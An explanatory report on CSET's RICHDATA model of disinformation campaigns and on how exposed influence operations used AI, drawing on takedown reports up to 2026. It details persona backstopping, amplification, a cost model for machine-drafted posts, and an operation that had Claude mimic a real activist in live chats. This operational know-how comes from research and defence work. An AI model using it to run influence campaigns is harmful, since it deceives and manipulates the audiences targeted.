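# CSET's RICHDATA framework: how AI was expected to strengthen each stage of a disinformation campaign, and what later evidence shows

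## The seven stages of a disinformation campaign

RICHDATA is a model of how people run a disinformation campaign, from studying an audience to changing what its members think or do. It comes from *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a two-part report published in December 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University that studies the security effects of new technologies. Part 1, by Katerina Sedova, Christine McNeill, Aurora Johnson, Aditi Joshi and Ido Wulkan, uses case studies to describe the techniques of human operators. Part 2 covers what machine learning could add to those techniques and what governments, platforms and researchers should do about it.

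Disinformation is false or misleading information spread on purpose. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does, and CSET treats disinformation campaigns as one kind. Influence operations can also use true material. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence stole and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In *Influence Operations Kill Chain* (August 2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier cites such leaks as examples of the "kernel of truth" that helps falsehoods spread.

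A kill chain is a model that splits an attack into stages so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. Cybersecurity adopted the idea from the military, and Lockheed Martin's 2011 Intrusion Kill Chain became the standard reference. CSET calls RICHDATA a disinformation kill chain. Its stages are reconnaissance, infrastructure, content, deployment, amplification, sustained engagement (trolling) and actualization.

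### From reconnaissance to actualization

The Russian operation PeaceData illustrates most of the stages. PeaceData was a website that posed as a news outlet, run in 2020 by the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" founded in Saint Petersburg. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists the PeaceData operators' actions one by one, alongside many other cases that Meta and outside researchers had exposed.

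During reconnaissance, the operator tries to learn who the audience is, what it already argues about and where it gathers. Much of this information is available without special access. According to the US Justice Department, the Internet Research Agency tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and the average number of comments per post. PeaceData's staff, who were looking for writers, searched social media for freelancers and looked for job sites that suited their target audience. The operator uses what it learns to decide which identities to invent next.

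Those identities are part of a campaign's infrastructure, which CSET describes as the messengers, personas, accounts and groups that carry its narratives. PeaceData's operators registered web domains, opened a PayPal account, set up profiles on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn, WhatsApp and two freelancing sites, and acquired fake friends and followers. They gave each persona a computer-generated face and a job title such as editor or deputy editor. They also used the same persona on several platforms so that anyone who looked up the name would find a history, a practice investigators call backstopping.

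Operators have also built personas with much less infrastructure. *Early Experiments with Personas* (2020), by the research firm Graphika, traces those of Secondary Infektion, another Russian operation. The first began writing in Russian in early 2014, attacking the Russian opposition and then Ukraine. Others followed in English and German. They mostly published long blog posts, and often reproduced articles that a single-use account had already put online. Building good infrastructure takes time. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), a paper on finding state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, uses earlier studies to reconstruct a typical campaign, in which the accounts first post harmless material for a while to attract followers. Schneier wants platforms to delete fake accounts early because an old account with a following is worth far more to its owner than a new one.

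Operators then need content for the accounts, which CSET describes as a "ceaseless flow" of posts, long articles, photos, memes and videos. Foreign operators have trouble finding fluent writers who know the audience. PeaceData's operators copied articles from real news sites, then recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for and paid them through PayPal. They also hired a professional translator and added a political slant to some of the pieces. Secondary Infektion relied heavily on forgeries, as Graphika describes in *The Techniques*.

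Deployment is the first release of that content to the public. Secondary Infektion once did this badly, posting a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "post and pray". The same operation made a better choice when it used BuzzFeed's community forum, which had no moderators and let it circulate links with "BuzzFeed" in the address. PeaceData's operators shared their links in Facebook groups whose politics matched the article. Russian military intelligence used a persona, "Alice Donovan", to submit articles by email to news websites, and some published them.

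Amplification means getting the campaign's material passed on. CSET says operators can do this with bots, the platforms' own ranking algorithms, and social engineering, which means tricking people into helping. In the crudest version, one fake account posts and other fake accounts share the post, so that it looks popular although no real person has seen it. PeaceData's operators asked their unwitting contributors to share the site's articles with their own networks, which brought in real readers. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* describes the turning point of a campaign as the moment when legitimate users begin to share or answer the planted material. Views, replies and shares from people outside the operation are called organic engagement.

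The next stage is sustained engagement, or trolling, which CSET compares to hand-to-hand combat. Instead of broadcasting, the operator argues with, provokes or harasses particular people, and sometimes stages conversations among fake accounts for others to join. The aim is to keep an audience involved and to wear down whoever contradicts the message. V_V, an anti-vaccine movement in France and Italy whose network Meta disrupted in late 2021, gave members a rank or number, trained recruits and assigned posting tasks in private channels. Members flooded their targets' posts with comments and down-votes and defaced personal photos with Nazi imagery. V_V is an imperfect example of covert influence, since many of its accounts belonged to real people posting as themselves, but it shows how much labor this stage requires because each exchange takes someone's time.

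In the final stage, actualization, the campaign achieves its goal of changing its targets' minds or getting them to act. Changed minds are hard to observe from outside, so most of the documented cases are actions. PeaceData's operators got an unwitting American contributor to run political advertisements on Facebook for them. V_V's members booked vaccination appointments in bulk and cancelled them at the last minute. Schneier describes operators who urge sympathizers to hold political rallies. CSET adds a slower outcome, in which a campaign gains enough of an organic following that nobody can tell it apart from a society's authentic discourse.

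### The marketing comparison and four aggravating trends

CSET compares a disinformation campaign to digital marketing with "malicious intent to disrupt and deceive". Reconnaissance corresponds to market research, infrastructure to a brand and its channels, amplification to paid reach, and actualization to the sale. The two are alike because they use the same platforms, which make money from attention and advertising and so collect data on users and tune their algorithms to hold their attention. CSET credits Sedova's team with showing how hostile actors use these data and algorithms to aim messages at narrow groups and mobilize people who do not know they are taking part. The campaigns may also be cheap because operators use systems that advertisers have already paid for.

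The blurring line between foreign and domestic operations is one of four trends that CSET says make the problem worse. PeaceData recruited writers in the countries it was targeting and published their work, and people associated with the Internet Research Agency worked from Ghana in early 2020, posing as a local nongovernmental organization. Domestic politicians and activists can also adopt the same techniques.

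Governments and other clients can also outsource campaigns to private companies that now sell influence as a service. A government that hires one gets skilled staff and some deniability, and a client without an intelligence agency can buy capabilities that once required such an agency.

The features that operators abuse are mostly ordinary ones. CSET calls this the dual-use nature of platform tools and of the applications built on them. The Internet Research Agency bought advertisements heavily in 2015 and 2016 through the same system as other advertisers. Platforms can respond only by taking something away from legitimate users too. Facebook did this when it removed its detailed ad-targeting options, a step that OODA Loop welcomed in its 2021 article *CSET Introduces a "Disinformation Kill Chain"*.

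The last trend is conflict over where harmful disinformation ends and protected speech begins. This conflict causes the most trouble late in a campaign. A platform can delete a fake editor's account without wronging anyone, but once a few thousand citizens have adopted the fake editor's claim, removing it means removing their sincere speech.

### Other ways to divide a campaign

Several people drew up kill chains for influence operations before CSET did, and others followed. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, started from "Operation Infektion", the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that spread the rumor that the United States had created HIV. His eight steps include finding divisions in a society, seeding distorted narratives, mixing them with truth, concealing the operators' role, denying involvement and planning for the long term. They focus more on strategy than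 RICHDATA, which has no stage for what operators do once someone accuses them.

Nimmo and Hutchins, a co-author of the Lockheed Martin paper, designed their ten phases for investigators and included only behavior that an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence. They did not put reconnaissance first because they reasoned that an operator who wants to study people on social media most likely already has an internet connection, an email address and a disguised account. They also included phases for testing a platform's defenses, evading detection and surviving a takedown.

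DISARM is the most detailed of the group and has the widest official use, including by the European Union's diplomatic service. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, describe its four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), which contain sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques. It includes the setting of objectives at the start and the assessment of results at the end, both of which RICHDATA leaves out. The nearest equivalents line up roughly like this:

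| RICHDATA | Nimmo and Hutchins | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information | Target audience analysis |
| Infrastructure | Acquiring assets; disguising assets | Establish social assets; establish legitimacy |
| Content | No separate phase | Develop narratives; develop content |
| Deployment | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement | Microtarget; select channels and affordances; conduct pump priming; deliver content |
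| Amplification | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement | Maximize exposure |
| Sustained engagement (trolling) | Targeted engagement | Drive online harms |
| Actualization | No separate phase | Drive offline activity |
| No equivalent stage | Coordinating and planning; testing platform defenses; evading detection; compromising assets; enabling longevity | Plan strategy; plan objectives; persist in the information environment; assess effectiveness |

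The gaps in the middle column mark stages that RICHDATA includes and Nimmo and Hutchins's scheme lacks. Nimmo and Hutchins have no phase for making content, so they file PeaceData's recruitment of native-language writers under evading detection. They have no phase for success either, since they count an attempt to engage people as engagement even if nobody answers. Studying whether cheaper writing changes more minds requires both stages, kept separate.

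### Do campaigns run in stages?

A kill chain is appealing because the defender has to break only one link to stop the attack. This is close to true of a computer intrusion, where the attacker takes a series of steps against a single network and each step depends on the one before. The Information Professionals Association's *CSET Study Unveils "RICHDATA" Disinformation Kill Chain* describes RICHDATA as a pyramid, which suggests that each stage likewise depends on the one beneath it.

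Schneier doubted from the start that influence operations follow a fixed sequence. He argued that the steps overlap, operators take them out of order, and one operation can spread over many platforms and news channels. In his August 2019 revision, he added that operators skip some steps and carry out others at the same time. He concluded that disrupting any one step is not enough to stop an operation.

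Later case studies support his point that campaigns can skip stages. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) applies DISARM to a Russian story that Ukraine had resold howitzers supplied by France, and finds five of the framework's sixteen tactics in it. Nothing in Nimmo and Hutchins's list for PeaceData looks like trolling. The evidence that stages overlap is more indirect. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues sorted operators' behavior in 80 incidents of foreign interference in elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024 into seven strategies, such as releasing a narrative, harassing opponents or flooding a conversation with noise. Operators combined at least two strategies in 74 of the incidents, and four was the most common number. The counts don't show timing, but an operator using four strategies is probably not finishing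 one before starting the next.

Defenders of stage models usually reply by dropping the claim that the stages occur in order and keeping the list of stages. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, use a five-stage chain to organize a study of how people judge news text. They grant that stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel, and that an operator can exploit someone without any tailored reconnaissance. They call their chain a "taxonomy for intervention", meaning a list of places where a defender could act. They were defending their own model, but the same argument can apply to RICHDATA, since CSET itself refers to "stages or building blocks".

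This seems a good answer to the complaint that real campaigns are untidy. It answers Schneier's other point less well, because Loth and colleagues still hold that a defender needs to interrupt only one stage, and that rule came from a setting where each step depends on the last. Without that dependence, the rule needs a separate argument for each stage. For example, a platform that ended all trolling would not have affected PeaceData. Accounts, content and some way of posting are different, because every online campaign needs them. Nimmo and Hutchins put the general claim more carefully in their summary, saying that breaking one link can disrupt at least part of an operation and breaking many can disrupt it comprehensively.

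Operators can rebuild even the parts of a campaign that are essential to it. After Meta blocked the first fake domains used by Doppelganger, a Russian operation that cloned the websites of European newspapers, its operators created hundreds of new ones to redirect readers to the clones. When Twitter removed a persona belonging to the Chinese operation Spamouflage, the operators took over existing accounts, gave them the persona's name and picture, and posted "This is my new account."

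## What the 2021 reports expected AI to do at each stage

Operators who have to keep rebuilding accounts and rewriting posts must pay staff to do it. In Part 2 of its report, CSET predicts that AI will increase the "speed, scale, and personalization" of disinformation campaigns. Part 2 appeared almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers machine learning in general, the methods by which computers learn patterns from data. Text generators, ad-targeting systems, fabricated photographs and automated accounts all depend on these methods.

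CSET described the use of AI in disinformation campaigns as "already underway". It also judged that language generators and deepfake tools (which fabricate realistic images, audio or video) were "already capable" of producing disinformation at scale and of impersonating people. It was less sure about social bots that pass as human and troll people with tailored messages. It said these "may soon" arrive and expected them to work alongside human operators. The claim that AI use was "already underway" is weaker than it sounds, because platforms' advertising and recommendation systems run on machine learning and operators had been exploiting those systems for years.

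### What machine learning would add

In reconnaissance, CSET expected AI to allow finer targeting. Algorithms find patterns that people have trouble seeing, and people leave so much data online that CSET thought the conditions "ideally suited" to aiming messages at individuals. A 2022 essay from the policy journal Just Security, which CSET carries on its website, adds "social listening", software that follows what people are discussing and picks out topics gaining attention. The gain could be large for an operator who now reads through groups by hand, but it is smaller for one who buys ads, since the platform already does the sorting.

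For infrastructure, the main technology was the generative adversarial network, which trains one program to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones. The fakes improve as the two programs compete. Generated faces make better disguises because there is no original photo for an investigator to find with an image search. Operators, including PeaceData, were already using such faces. But the faces probably save little work, because a persona also needs a history and followers, which a generated portrait doesn't provide.

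CSET made its largest claim about existing technology when discussing content, saying that the tools could already manufacture "viral disinformation at scale". A language model replaces paid writing time and can write fluently in a language the operator's staff speak badly. But "viral" is an overstatement, because posts spread only if other people choose to share them.

The gains in deployment and amplification are more indirect. An operator who can generate text easily can test many versions of a claim by releasing them all, then drop the ones that draw few replies. In amplification, machine learning could make bots behave more like people, so that platforms take longer to remove them. The Just Security essay points out that bot-detection services publish their training data, which bot makers can also train on.

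The forecast was boldest and least certain about sustained engagement. A bot that could sustain an argument would save more labor at this stage than at any other. CSET put this possibility in the headline of its release, "Not Your Mother's Trolls", according to OODA Loop's *CSET Releases Part II of Series*. The Just Security essay was more confident than CSET and predicted that operators would soon mass-produce fully autonomous bots.

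This forecast includes no AI technology specific to actualization. AI could help change minds or bring people out to demonstrate only by improving the earlier stages, and those gains might not carry over. A campaign that posts ten times as much, for example, does not necessarily persuade ten times as many people.

### The GPT-3 tests

CSET had direct evidence for the claim about text. In May 2021, Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova published CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of GPT-3. The model was then OpenAI's leading language model and was not open to the public, but OpenAI gave the researchers free access. They tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, often with a person writing the prompts and choosing among the results.

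GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help to do so. It could also expand a headline into a medium-length story, and did this more consistently after the researchers trained it further on suitable examples. It rewrote news articles with a new slant reasonably well, though that trial was small.

The researchers also had GPT-3 imitate QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of cryptic anonymous posts. GPT-3 tended to lose track of its argument and make false statements. Vice reported that the researchers thought these faults mattered little here, because QAnon's own messages are vague and full of lies. This reasoning is sound for conspiracy theories but doesn't apply to a fake news site, where an obvious error can expose the operation.

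The last two tasks came closer to persuasion. In one, a person working with GPT-3 could write credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes. For the other, the team showed people short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, then surveyed them about foreign policy. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled, a result that Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) singled out. The effect may not carry over to a real campaign, where messages have to compete for attention with everything else on the screen. Because humans selected the messages, it is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from GPT-3.

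CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in an operation but would help them produce moderate- to high-quality messages at a much greater scale. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), GPT-3 could not have done the Internet Research Agency's whole job, but it would have let the staff write more and try out many variants of a message.

These tests measured capability, with almost no evidence from real campaigns. Breaking Defense (2021) noted that the researchers drew no explicit link to any known operation. The same article mentions a Chinese operation that, according to the security firm Mandiant, tried and failed to start protests in the United States over COVID-19. It isn't obvious that more or better text would have brought people onto the street. Evidence of deepfakes was also limited. The Just Security essay found few political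 ones in the 2020 US presidential election, and said that simple editing and misleading captions were still far more common than AI-generated media.

### What a machine-drafted post costs

Even a capable model might not be worth using, because propaganda writers are cheap. Experts at a 2020 workshop on GPT-3 disagreed about whether automation would save money at all. Musser tried to settle the question in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which compares a person who writes short social media posts with a person who reviews a model's drafts. The comparison needs five quantities:

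- *w*, the worker's hourly wage
- *L*, the number of posts a person can write in an hour
- *α*, how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post
- *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit
- *c*, the cost of running the model to produce one draft

A human-written post costs *w* / *L*. A reviewed machine draft costs *w* / (*α* × *L*) + *c*, and because the operator also pays for rejected drafts, a usable post costs that sum divided by *p*. Since *c* is tiny compared with wages, machine drafting is cheaper roughly when *α* × *p* is greater than 1. This means reviewing must be faster than writing by a factor greater than the average number of drafts needed to get a usable one.

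Musser took figures for wages and output from press reports on Russian operations. Job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered about $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit, offered $1.41 to $2.78 in 2022 and expected 200 comments per shift. Older reporting suggested that workers wrote only five or six tweets an hour. Musser drew at random from the full ranges of wages and output and got an average cost of 44 cents per human-written post.

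Suppose a writer earns $5.50 an hour and produces 12.5 posts in that time, at 44 cents each. A reviewer on the same wage who works four times as fast gets through 50 drafts an hour, at 11 cents each. Running the model adds perhaps one cent per draft, which is within Musser's range, for a total of 12 cents. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 24 cents, and the operator saves 45 percent. If only a quarter are usable, each costs 48 cents, which is more than the writer's 44. The break-even point in this example is about 27 percent usable drafts. Musser estimates a break-even point of roughly 25 percent, and savings of up to 70 percent with a highly reliable model.

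The reviewing speed is the least well-supported number. Nobody had timed propagandists, so Musser looked at studies of other workers. In one, programmers accepted a quarter of an AI tool's suggestions and became 6 percent more productive overall, which implies that reviewing was a little over four times as fast as writing. Reviewing a tweet may well be quicker than reviewing code.

Cheaper computing saves little in this model. If the one-cent computing cost fell to zero, the 24-cent post would cost 22 cents. Dropping the reviewer would save much more, cutting the cost of a post to about a cent. Musser thought most campaigns were unlikely to do without a reviewer with the models of 2023, except where the aim is to distract people and the quality of each post doesn't matter.

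The savings also apply only to writing. Musser warns that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding places to post than on writing. If writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70 percent saving on it lowers the total by 14 percent. Investigators often catch human operators because they save time by pasting the same text repeatedly. A language model can word each post differently, a benefit that Musser's cost model leaves out and that could matter more than the money saved.

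### The 2023 restatement

CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, gathered 30 experts for a workshop in October 2021. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* followed in January 2023, with Sedova and Musser among its authors. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) limited the paper to text because they thought that researchers had neglected it in favor of images and video, that readers would find it especially hard to recognize as AI-generated, and that access to text generators was spreading quickly.

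The forecast covered actors, behavior and content, following a scheme that the disinformation researcher Camille François introduced in 2019. Lower costs would draw in more actors and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda. The first change in behavior would be larger campaigns, and expensive tactics such as testing messages across platforms would become cheaper. New tactics might also appear, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. Content would improve most for propagandists who don't know their targets' language or culture well, and it would be harder to detect because campaigns would no longer reuse the same text.

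Goldstein and colleagues made a "high confidence judgment" that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how they would be used. The 2021 report had not separated these two points. They said the use would depend on factors including whether propagandists would invest in their own models, whether governments would agree on norms against such use, and when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public. The last of these had already happened with the release of ChatGPT, about six weeks before the paper came out.

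For countermeasures, they used a kill chain with four points of intervention instead of RICHDATA. They based it on what a propagandist needs in order to use a language model. Someone has to build a model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the output has to reach an audience, and the audience has to believe it. This scheme suits their question better because RICHDATA begins when an operator starts work, which leaves out the decisions an AI developer makes months earlier. Its drawback is that it puts everything from infrastructure to trolling under one heading, dissemination.

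Goldstein and colleagues used the four points to compare very different remedies and found no single solution. Developers could train models on "radioactive data", which leaves a detectable trace in what the models produce. AI companies could restrict access, platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a person, and schools could teach media literacy. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Forecasting misuse*, gives the questions for judging each remedy, including whether the people who must act have a reason to do so and what harm the remedy could cause.

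Musser's cost model supports their caution about access. A company that watches for abuse and closes propagandists' accounts raises their costs, but only up to the cost of switching to a model that anyone can download. Musser also found that even governments running many large campaigns a year would probably not save money by training their own models instead of using ones others had built.

### Nine recommendations and what became of them

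CSET concluded in 2021 that AI-powered campaigns were "likely inevitable" but "might not be altogether disruptive if societies act now". This forecast is hard to prove wrong, because a few quiet years could mean either that the defenses worked or that the threat was smaller than CSET thought. It is easier to judge if societies did not act, so evaluating it requires knowing whether CSET's recommendations were followed.

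There were nine, and the first combined several technical measures. Sorted by the stage that each would mainly interrupt, they look like this:

| Stage | What CSET recommended |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Keep operators and their proxies away from user data (technical measures) |
| Infrastructure | Share threat information across platforms; examine and deter firms that sell influence |
| Content | Set standards for tracing synthetic media (technical measures); test products for abuse before release; adopt ethical rules for publishing AI research |
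| Deployment | Build an early warning system with government, industry and allied countries |
| Amplification | Help news media report on disinformation without spreading it; reform recommendation algorithms |
| Sustained engagement (trolling) | Label chatbots (technical measures) |
| Actualization | Educate the public |

The early warning system has fared worst. CSET wanted the federal government at its center, and the government has since stopped doing most of this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor the following April. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put employees who worked on election disinformation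 on leave. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The administration argued that such work had led to the censorship of Americans. CSET had listed the conflict over protected speech among the trends that would make disinformation worse, and that conflict led to the loss of much of the planned defense. Even before the closures, the joint study had described the American approach as "fractured", CyberScoop reported in January 2023.

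Cooperation between platforms and outside researchers has also declined in the United States. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in August 2024. Stanford wound down much of the Internet Observatory's work that year, after lawsuits and congressional investigations. In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to data and to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling, which is close to what CSET wanted for recommendation algorithms.

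Some of the narrower proposals did better. A 2024 US law bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, though an operator can still learn a lot from public posts. The US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies behind Doppelganger in March 2024. News organizations showed more restraint that summer, when several chose not to publish documents that Iranian hackers had stolen from Donald Trump's campaign.

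The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but covert operators have every reason to ignore that rule. To help trace synthetic media, major AI companies and camera makers have adopted a common format for recording where an image came from. However, a screenshot removes the record, and text loses any such record when someone copies and pastes it.

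At the content stage, the leading AI companies now routinely test their models for misuse before release, as CSET asked. Its proposal for restraint in publication has had much less effect. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have released capable models that anyone can download, and an operator can run one privately without a company monitoring the account.

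## What exposed operations have used AI for

When an operator uses a commercial chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of every request. Those records are the basis of many takedown reports, in which an AI company, platform or research firm describes an operation it found and usually shut down. OpenAI alone exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

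Many takedown reports rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before joining OpenAI as an investigator. It measures how far an operation has spread:

- **Category One:** the material stays within one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it appears on several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform, but not both.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
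- **Category Four:** media outlets outside social media pick it up.
- **Category Five:** prominent people, such as celebrities or politicians, take it up.
- **Category Six:** it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

The scale is practical because investigators can apply it without knowing what anyone believes, but a high rating is not evidence that the operation persuaded people.

### Operation Dark Clark, stage by stage

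The furthest-reaching operation OpenAI has disrupted is Dark Clark, a Russian campaign in Latin America. It is the first operation the company has rated Category Five, and one of two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026. The operators mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

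The published accounts describe no audience research, with or without AI, so they provide no evidence on the reconnaissance stage. They cover infrastructure in much more detail. The operators' main asset was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they used a persona, "Mia Clark", to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI inferred who was in charge from the operators' ChatGPT-generated reports, which discussed wage scales and whom to hire or fire.

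People also produced most of the center's content. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by the local staff. The operators used ChatGPT to produce forgeries, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In one recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz.

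Deployment depended on timing and disguise. The operators released the water recording in May 2026, while Bolivians were protesting against their government. In Peru, the operators said they used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. ChatGPT may have helped with the wording, since the operators used it to translate and edit material, but nothing suggests that they used it to choose the timing or the target.

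Journalists and officials then did much of the amplification. Peruvian and Polish outlets ran stories about a school event. Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Bolivia's government denied the water story, and Johnson treats such denials as a sign of how far the operation had spread. None of the published accounts describes trolling.

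The school events are the clearest example of actualization in any recent takedown report. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs, and the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish news story about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who say they support Bandera. The operators needed a plausible sender's address and an old Polish-Ukrainian grievance, neither of which requires AI.

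The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unidentified superior, which fits none of the seven stages. In DISARM, this would probably fall under assessing effectiveness, although the assessments were unreliable because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the shortcut of writing reports with ChatGPT "helped get them caught".

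Dark Clark looks a lot like PeaceData, which also used invented editors to hire unwitting writers. OpenAI made the same comparison, and wrote that the two operations in its report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

### Where other operators used AI

Other operators have relied on AI more heavily. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), written for the research firm Graphika, reviews nine operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which operators used the company's model, Claude.

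The most ambitious plans for reconnaissance come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. GoLaxy claimed to have built AI into systems that collect data, profile users and write messages tailored to them, for use in large campaigns. Pamir Consulting alleges that the company has links to the Chinese military. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but the company had reason to exaggerate what its product could do. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign of this kind.

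Investigators have since found operators using parts of the kind of AI profiling system that GoLaxy described. In Malaysia, Anthropic exposed a commercial platform linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, and it managed about a thousand fake accounts. Another network, aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Neither operation is known to have reached a wide audience, and neither involved GoLaxy's own system.

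AI has made the biggest visible difference to the number of websites that operations run. CopyCop, a Russian operation related to a site that Morgan Wack and colleagues have studied, set up more than 200 in 2025. Many imitated media and political organizations in the United States, France and Canada, and others posed as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, had 11 domains and 16 social media accounts, and used AI to make logos for its supposed news outlets.

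Most of the content on these sites came from other outlets' reporting. CopyCop's operators used language models to copy, translate and edit articles from mainstream media, and Falsos Amigos published AI summaries and translations of stories from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. LKM Company's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some of these sites rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests that the agency had either several clients or no client with firm political views.

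One person can now produce a lot of this material. An operator in rural Bangladesh who supported the Awami League party used 29 Claude accounts and a custom program to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories for video channels. The operator aimed them at villagers with limited literacy. In Kenya, another person ordered political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same workflow to promote retail brands.

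The quality of this work is often poor. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found AI prompts that CopyCop's operators had left in articles by mistake, and CGTN's logo on images whose source was supposed to be hidden. The best counterexample is Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time as Dark Clark. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. This fits the 2023 forecast that language models would help most where propagandists don't write the target language well.

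The International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, used AI to advertise research that it had apparently copied. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) linked the institute to Russian ChatGPT accounts, whose operators asked for social media posts, mostly in English. Much of the academic work on the institute's website appears to be copied and credited to the wrong people, according to *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Copying a paper takes even less effort than generating one, and the copy contains real scholarship. The institute also listed at least three current and former CFR experts as affiliates, none of whom had heard of it, according to CFR.

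In deployment and amplification, operators have used AI mainly to write software and handle routine tasks. The Bangladeshi operator had a script that scheduled YouTube uploads up to a month ahead. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that were probably Chinese. OpenAI's full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes their requests for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and for help with chores such as extracting usernames and formatting worksheets. The operators also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. The Malaysian platform let users choose how many artificial views an account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister.

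CSET's forecast was least certain about sustained engagement, and few exposed operations have used AI for more than batches of comments at this stage. Sneer Review, a probably Chinese operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025, generated short posts and replies to them. Bogus Bylines did the same in English and Persian, and got few replies from anyone else.

The MEK-aligned network went much further, having Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation was close to the personalized chatbot that the 2021 and 2023 reports had predicted, but it relied on the activist's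 existing relationships, which a newly invented persona would not have.

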